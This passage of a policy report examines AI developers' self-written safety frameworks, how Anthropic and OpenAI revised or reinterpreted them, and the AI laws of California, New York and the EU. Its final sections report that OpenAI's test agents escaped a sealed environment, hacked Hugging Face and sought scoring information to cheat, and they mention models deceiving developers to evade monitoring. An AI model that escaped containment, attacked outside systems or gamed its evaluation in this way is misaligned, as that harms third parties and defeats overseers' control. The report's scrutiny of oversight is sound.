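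Those who welcomed the accord disagreed about how much it had achieved. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Londono, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, called the companies' voluntary commitments with the White House "in many ways a positive step" but thought they left some questions about governing advanced AI unanswered (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

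### Who audits the auditors

The accord requires an independent auditor but doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its safety controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expected to do well. Desai proposes minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties to the company, and independent reviews of their work. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from strict rules on who may do them, but the accord does leave these questions open.

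Under a consent decree, only the judge can dismiss the monitor, so a city can't remove one whose findings it dislikes. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and nothing in the four layers would stop it from choosing a more agreeable one the next year.

The internal layers have a different weakness, because executives can ignore their own staff. On the day of the signing, Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team would not have helped if executives had dismissed its warnings too. The board committee is supposed to catch such cases, so its members will have to be willing to overrule the chief executive.

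Gallagher's objection would apply even to a fully independent auditor, because an audit can only be as demanding as its standards, and a company that writes its own standards can make them easy to pass. In American financial auditing, a separate nonprofit board writes the accounting rules, a federal regulator oversees the board, and companies must follow the rules. Gallagher favors something similar for AI, such as a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark under which the government would define the results it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

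Under the accord, each company is to have its own minimum standards in place by January, so an auditor hired in December will probably have to judge the company against rules it has only just written. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. This could make it harder for any one company to set very low standards, although the companies would still write the standards themselves.

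## Anthropic and OpenAI: companies that rewrite and interpret their own safety frameworks

Under the 2026 accord, auditors will judge each company against standards it wrote itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked under their own safety rules since 2023. They have kept some, broken a few, and changed or reinterpreted others, in one case eight days before the rule first applied.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

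In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI developer to publish a frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 is supposed to keep people with modest skills and money from getting a model's help with chemical or biological weapons, and to keep thieves from copying the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards much stronger models would need.

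If safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic was to stop training and releasing models until they were. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research organization GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pause had an exception from the start. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version greatly widened the exception. It let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then press the US government to act. The pause therefore depended on rivals'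 behavior from October 2024 at the latest, but the exception was in a footnote and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

| | 2023 (version 1.0) | 2024–2025 (versions 2.0–2.2) | 2026 (versions 3.0–3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a threshold before stronger safeguards are ready | Pause | Pause | Report the risk publicly; delay only if rivals are well behind or have strong safeguards |
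| A rival is less careful | Loosen rules only in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards | No duty to pause |
| Regular checks | Tests every three months | Tests every six months | Report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without the agreement of a regulator or court. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors.

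### Missed tests and late changes

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four lapses, which are still listed in its public log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had changed its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the text required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one subject, Anthropic had not designed the tests to give the early warning the policy called for, a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power.

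Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is hardly worrying. The company also deserves credit for reporting them, since outsiders could hardly have found them. But it resolved two of the four by relaxing the rule. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse, and it dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure. Both reasons are sensible, as were Minneapolis's reasons for moving its deadlines, but Minneapolis could not move them on its own.

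Anthropic loosened two more rules in the two months before it first used ASL-3. It had originally committed to define its tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, so it would have needed ASL-4 tests by the time it had an ASL-3 model. It dropped that commitment on March 31, 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels. On May 14 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that its protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal a model. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a foreign state's control.

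Eight days later, on May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's published reason for the change was that the main danger from such a model is many users getting around its safeguards, not an employee stealing a copy. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, has said that some staff had believed ASL-3 covered employees with authorized access, and that he thought this goal unrealistic in the time available. His more practical explanation is compatible with the published one, but it does not appear in the policy.

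The release of Opus 4 is nevertheless the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help people make weapons, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, although it had not established that the model had this ability. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have become so good at blocking attempts to trick its models without something like the policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities.

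### Version 3.0 drops the promise to pause alone

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire safety framework with Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

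Anthropic's unconditional commitments are modest. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead anyway. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. Security strong enough to stop government hackers, which the old policy reserved for ASL-4, is now only a recommendation to the industry.

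Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, but only if the model is "highly capable", roughly meaning that it could replace or dramatically speed up top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

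Neither promise covers a careless competitor that is close behind. That is probably the most likely case, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Version 3.1, released five weeks after 3.0, clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should, which a company can do without a policy.

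On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, so the timing looks convenient in this respect.

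However, crossing AI R&D-4 would mainly have required Anthropic to write a case showing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. It had already promised a report on sabotage risks for any new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day. The more demanding requirements applied at higher thresholds, which Karnofsky wrote that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching within two years. Anthropic therefore changed the rule before it applied, but the company was not about to face a pause.

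### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post published with version 3.0. It had hoped that its models would cross thresholds clearly enough to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, the models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

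The federal government had meanwhile turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. A company acting on its own may also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for higher levels. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that its top security level, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

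Karnofsky also wanted to remove pressure on Anthropic's judgments about its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down, at great cost and, in his view, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to call the safeguards adequate, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

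Karnofsky's account of the pressure is credible because it reflects badly on his employer. His assurance that the pressure had no effect is weaker evidence, because he advised on the decisions himself and Anthropic had just acknowledged that one of them rested on subjective judgment. People under pressure usually think their judgments are reasonable. Cleveland's investigators admitted trying to put accused officers in the best possible light, but federal lawyers could at least reread the evidence later. Outside evaluators have since begun to review Anthropic's risk reports, which may make its judgments easier to check.

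He also objected to the idea that strict promises are always better, because a rigid rule can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong safeguard, or tempt staff to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

### When is it costly to be careful alone?

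The main argument for version 3.0 is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. Anthropic adds that it would then be unable to do safety research on the best models. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which also describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

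Police departments don't face this competitive pressure. When New York restricted its officers' use of guns in 1972, no rival department with looser rules could take over policing the city.

The argument is sound for some pauses but not others. Suppose, as an invented example, that the danger from extremely powerful AI depends on which company builds it first. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company is first and 30% if a careless one is. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 20%.

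overall risk = (chance careful company is first × its risk) + (chance careless company is first × its risk)

Suppose the careful company now pauses to improve its safeguards, which cuts its own risk from 10% to 5% but shrinks its lead. If its chance of being first falls from 50% to 20%, the overall risk rises to 25%. If its chance falls only to 45%, the overall risk drops to just under 19%. In this example, pausing reduces the overall risk as long as the careful company still has more than a 40% chance of being first.

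The argument therefore depends on how much ground a company loses by pausing, and it may lose little in a short pause. The argument is much stronger against an open-ended promise to stop until the safeguards are perfect than against a promise to stop for a month or two. Anthropic could have kept a limited version of its pledge, such as a fixed delay whenever a model crossed a threshold.

The argument also assumes that the company making it is the careful one. Every developer can believe this about itself.

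### What the critics say

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came around to most of it. They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Openly breaking the old pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a report that admits a high risk and justifies the release will not cause the same alarm. They also worry that companies that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

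The critics' strongest argument uses Anthropic's own reasoning. If the problem is that no company can justify stopping alone, the solution is regulation that binds them all, and the critics thought Anthropic was pushing for it less than its reasoning implied it should. Amodei has since proposed a federal law that would let the government block dangerous releases and internal training, which partly answers this criticism.

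They would also have liked more promises that don't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic could have committed, without losing the race, to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or to board approval before releasing any model above a certain ability. Under the new policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the trust only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous.

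Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise they had never expected it to keep. That is a fair defense of the change, but it reflects poorly on the original promise.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was less forgiving. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he treated the rewrite as a question of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He noted that Karnofsky had not worked there when the company made its commitments. At least one outside critic recalled Anthropic employees insisting that the policy, unlike the company's vaguer assurances, was a promise the company should be held to. Because of the escape clause, Anthropic did not literally break its word, but the clause is a weaker excuse when the company's own staff had described the policy as a promise.

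### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and some changes made it stricter. From April 29 the Long-Term Benefit Trust could demand an outside review of a Risk Report and had to approve the choice of reviewer. From July 8 Anthropic had to disclose whenever it removed material from the public version.

Other changes went the opposite way. Version 3.0 had promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July text, requires the company to show them to at least 200 employees and give the rest a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said it was growing and some details were too sensitive to share so widely. Version 3.0 had relied on a large number of employees to object if the public version hid too much, and fewer people can now make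 that check.

Version 3.0's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July the threshold was stricter in one way, because the damage only had to be comparable to COVID-19, but looser in another, because the model had to be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit.

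The threshold for automated AI research matters most, because the promises to delay and the duty to seek outside review both depend on it. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the speed at which AI improves. Version 3.1 uses the second meaning, which is much harder to reach, because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make AI improve twice as fast.

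The July text gives an example of doubling. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed it by the same amount, leaving the overall pace normal. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case the trend might stay steady. This reading is defensible, but it means that models could be doing a very large share of the research without triggering the rules designed for that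 situation.

Anthropic described the April change as a clarification and admitted in July that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". That is probably true, because nobody has measured anything like this before. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is improving a threshold's definition or raising the threshold as its models approach it.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic announced a training delay nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that companies should slow AI progress so that safety work can keep up. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new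 essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

The policy did not require the delay, so both sides can cite the delay as evidence. Karnofsky can point out that a company without a rigid promise still stopped when it judged its safeguards too weak. A critic can reply that Anthropic itself chose the standard and the length of the delay, and could equally have chosen not to stop. Amodei writes in the essay that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

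The delay was also hard to check from outside. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on an online forum in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving to the next stage as planned. Another replied that such a public false claim would probably produce a whistleblower. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised a related point after Anthropic made earlier, temporary changes to its pace, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

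The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modeled the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, about a twentieth of the six weeks, and thought this slightly too low. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a close race. Both can be right, because six weeks can matter commercially and still do little to postpone the dangers.

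The six-week delay may be more valuable than the forecast implies, because Anthropic wanted the time to strengthen its security, which the forecast did not measure. The delay also gives some evidence on the argument about acting alone. If Anthropic really could wait six weeks, a short pause does not automatically make a leading developer lose its place.

At the same time, Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimated that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of most office work by about four. Häggström (2026) dismissed 14 days as far too short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic calls the waiting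 period an experiment, so the company could end it without breaking a promise.

### OpenAI and the 20% pledge

OpenAI made its most specific early promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

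Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. He also found that nobody had settled how to calculate the figure. Suppose OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The pledge might have meant 20 units every year for four years, or 80 in total, or it might have meant only 20 units over the four years, nearly all of which could come in the last year. On either reading, the team's share of the company's computing power would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips.

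The vague wording gave OpenAI some room to argue that it still had until 2027. But OpenAI broke its promise to supply the team when it refused the team's requests and then closed it. A pledge with an annual figure would have exposed the shortfall within a year, without anyone having to resign.

### The clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Models with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity need safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capability also need them during development. The new version added a clause allowing OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

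OpenAI can use the clause only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition makes the clause stricter, in at least one way, than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which did not commit Anthropic to stronger safeguards than its competitor's. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. If two developers both had such a clause, they could take turns lowering their safeguards slightly until both were far below where they started. Requiring each to keep stronger safeguards than its rival would slow this but not stop it, because the rival's safeguards could keep getting weaker.

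### A coding model and an ambiguous sentence

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that also challenged xAI and Google, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group argued that once a model's hacking ability was High, the framework called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and that OpenAI had not fully applied them. California had by then made it illegal for large developers to ignore their published frameworks, so the alleged breach could also have violated the law.

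OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this interpretation in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, and had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts that the model lacked such autonomy.

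The interpretation makes some sense, because a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out a harmful plan. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It also published the interpretation with the model instead of amending the framework beforehand. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. If it was ambiguous, OpenAI could have fixed the sentence at any time in the ten months after writing it.

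### Kept, broken, reinterpreted or rewritten

A company keeps a rule when it does what the text in force requires, and otherwise breaks it. It reinterprets a rule when it leaves the words unchanged but adopts a reading that permits what it is doing. It rewrites a rule when it changes the words.

| Episode | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing lapses, disclosed 2024 | Broken, in minor ways | Late or incomplete tests |
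| Anthropic's duty to prepare ASL-4 tests, 2025 | Rewritten | Dropped 52 days before ASL-3 began |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, 2025 | Rewritten | Narrowed eight days before ASL-3 began |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2025 | Kept | Applied as a precaution |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, 2026 | Kept | Published for Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Rewritten | Replaced by conditional promises |
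| Anthropic's AI research threshold, 2026 | Rewritten | Redefined three times |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Kept so far | Runs to January; no rule required it |
| OpenAI's 20% pledge, 2023 | Broken, on the available evidence | Team reportedly never got the computing power |
| OpenAI's safeguards when rivals are careless, 2025 | Rewritten | New clause allows lower safeguards |
| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Reinterpreted | Company read in a second condition |

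The companies' clear breaches are a handful of late or imperfect tests and a broken pledge that was never precise. Someone who checked only whether the companies followed the rules in force would conclude that they have behaved well. Philadelphia's police would have passed the same check after 1974 because the department had abolished its shooting rule.

Rewriting a framework is hard to call a breach because the company always reserved the right to do it. Anthropic has called its policy a living document from the beginning, and it publishes the old versions, the changes and its reasons. Some revision is necessary, since a rule written in 2023 for chatbots could not fit models that run code and operate computers. A useful test compares a company's conduct with the version in force when outsiders began to rely on the framework. By that standard, the promise to pause is the most serious loss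 in the table, even though Anthropic never released a model without the safeguards required for a threshold it said the model had crossed.

Timing also matters, because a company that loosens a rule years before it applies is probably acting on something it has learned, while one that loosens it a week before a launch may be doing so to release the product. Judged by timing, the ASL-3 security change looks worse than the change to the pause commitment, although its effect was much smaller. To address this, companies could apply changes that weaken a rule only to models whose training starts afterward, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to do so.

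Reinterpretation is even harder to identify, because the company that wrote the commitment also decides what it means. When Cleveland and its monitor disagreed about access to police records, a judge settled it in a few weeks. In contract cases, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, partly to discourage vague drafting. OpenAI, by contrast, drafted its framework alone and then interpreted ambiguous wording in its own favor.

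## California, New York and the European Union: laws that enforce AI developers' frameworks

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it decided for itself what an unclear sentence in its framework meant. A California law that had taken effect a few weeks earlier lets the state's attorney general take a dispute like that to court. New York's similar law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026.

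### California: a company must keep its own promises

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The main duties fall only on those with revenue above $500 million a year, which must:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, among them danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, theft of model weights and the company's own internal use of its models
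- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its tests for catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger
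- publish any material change to the framework, with a reason, within 30 days.

Only the attorney general can sue for these breaches, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company commits a violation if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a violation to the authorities. Companies below the revenue line must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not mention those companies.

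SB 53 sets almost no minimum standard of safety. A company has to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, but the approach can be weak. A company that promises to hold back a model until foreign spies can't steal it breaks the law by releasing the model sooner, while one that promises only to consider the danger from spies can release the same model legally. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

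The company can also lower its standard at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons. SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic's last-minute change to its ASL-3 security standard.

California legislators weakened the bill late in the process. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and required actual harm for some kinds of incident to be reportable. A company that loses control of a model therefore has to report it as a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can be a reportable incident without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,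 or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The public won't see the incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without names.

### New York: similar duties and a permanent office

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have set a minimum standard that a company could not meet just by following its own plan. The bill also carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

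Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators agreed to change it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her objection that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her objection was reasonable, because a developer could not have known in advance which risks a court would call unreasonable. The final version solved this problem by removing the standard instead of defining it. It also left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

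The final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies most of SB 53 and is stricter in a few places. Companies must describe their safeguards "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. The penalty rises to $3 million for each violation after the first.

The larger difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers will file a statement with it every two years, naming their main owners, and pay its running costs. The office can write regulations, including new reporting and publication duties, so it could decide how much detail developers must give. It is much less clear whether it can set safety thresholds. But permanent staff assigned to read these documents could notice when a company starts to neglect its commitments, as New Jersey's state agency was meant to do for that state's police after federal oversight ended.

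### The European Union: regulators judge the safeguards

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. All developers of such models must document them. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of models that pose this risk must also test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

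Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta refused to sign. Signatories write a safety framework, much as they do in California, but the Commission can find a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company fully followed its framework. Nobody knows yet how strict the standard for adequate safeguards is, because no court has interpreted it. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market.

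The fines are much larger as well:

maximum fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A company with turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Under SB 53, a court would have to find hundreds of separate violations to reach a similar sum. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

| | California | New York | European Union |
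|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
| Standard | The company's own framework | The company's own framework, described in detail | Adequate safeguards, as the Commission judges them |
| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
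| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### One document for the law and another for everything else

Anthropic created a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in response to SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks developers should do. OpenAI divides its commitments the same way between its Frontier Governance Framework and its older Preparedness Framework. Each company has to follow its legal document but can rewrite its voluntary one without explaining the change to any government.

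When a company has two documents, a breach is harder to establish because an accuser must show that the broken rule is in the one the law covers. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the Preparedness Framework, as if California law bound OpenAI to it. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

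SB 53 still covers the voluntary policies in part. It forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. Its definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling such risk, is also broad enough for a prosecutor to argue that a voluntary policy qualifies, though no court has ruled on that question.

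Companies have a respectable reason to separate the two. A company with a single document would probably publish a duller and weaker one, because lawyers who must defend every sentence in court will remove anything uncertain. With two, it can set ambitious goals in public and still give the state firm commitments. But readers may assume the ambitious document is the enforceable one.

### Do companies promise less once promises are enforceable?

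SB 53 gives AI developers a reason to promise less. California can penalize a company for breaking a strict rule in its own framework but not for writing a lenient one, so each additional promise adds legal risk and no legal benefit.

With a maximum penalty of $1 million, that risk is small. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of missing a testing deadline it promised to meet, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, which is trivial for a business with billions in revenue. Bad publicity from a lawsuit or a European fine would cost far more.

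The evidence so far is thin. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which fits the theory that enforceable laws lead companies to weaken their promises. But the wide exception to that promise and OpenAI's clause about careless competitors both predate SB 53, so the law can't be the main cause.

Police reform suggests that who writes a commitment matters more than whether a court can enforce it. Chicago's decree is long even though a judge can enforce all of it, because the state attorney general negotiated it with the city. An AI developer writes its framework for California without having to negotiate it with anyone. A legal minimum for these frameworks would partly make up for the lack of negotiation.

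### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". During a cybersecurity test, its AI agents had escaped an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI said the models were looking for information to help them cheat on the test, and found it, according to a CNBC account quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

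OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping.

The victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did. This is more worrying for self-enforcement than the attack itself, because OpenAI can apply its rules only to conduct it notices. Oakland's 2015 police scandal also came to light without an audit.

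The incident also shows how little California's SB 53 requires a company to report. If nobody was hurt, it was not a reportable loss of control under that law. OpenAI might have had to report it as deception by a model if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls and the state could show a much greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days.

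### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. The complaint's first page cites two older state laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. A public nuisance is a harm to the community, in this case the danger to anyone with a computer on the internet. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

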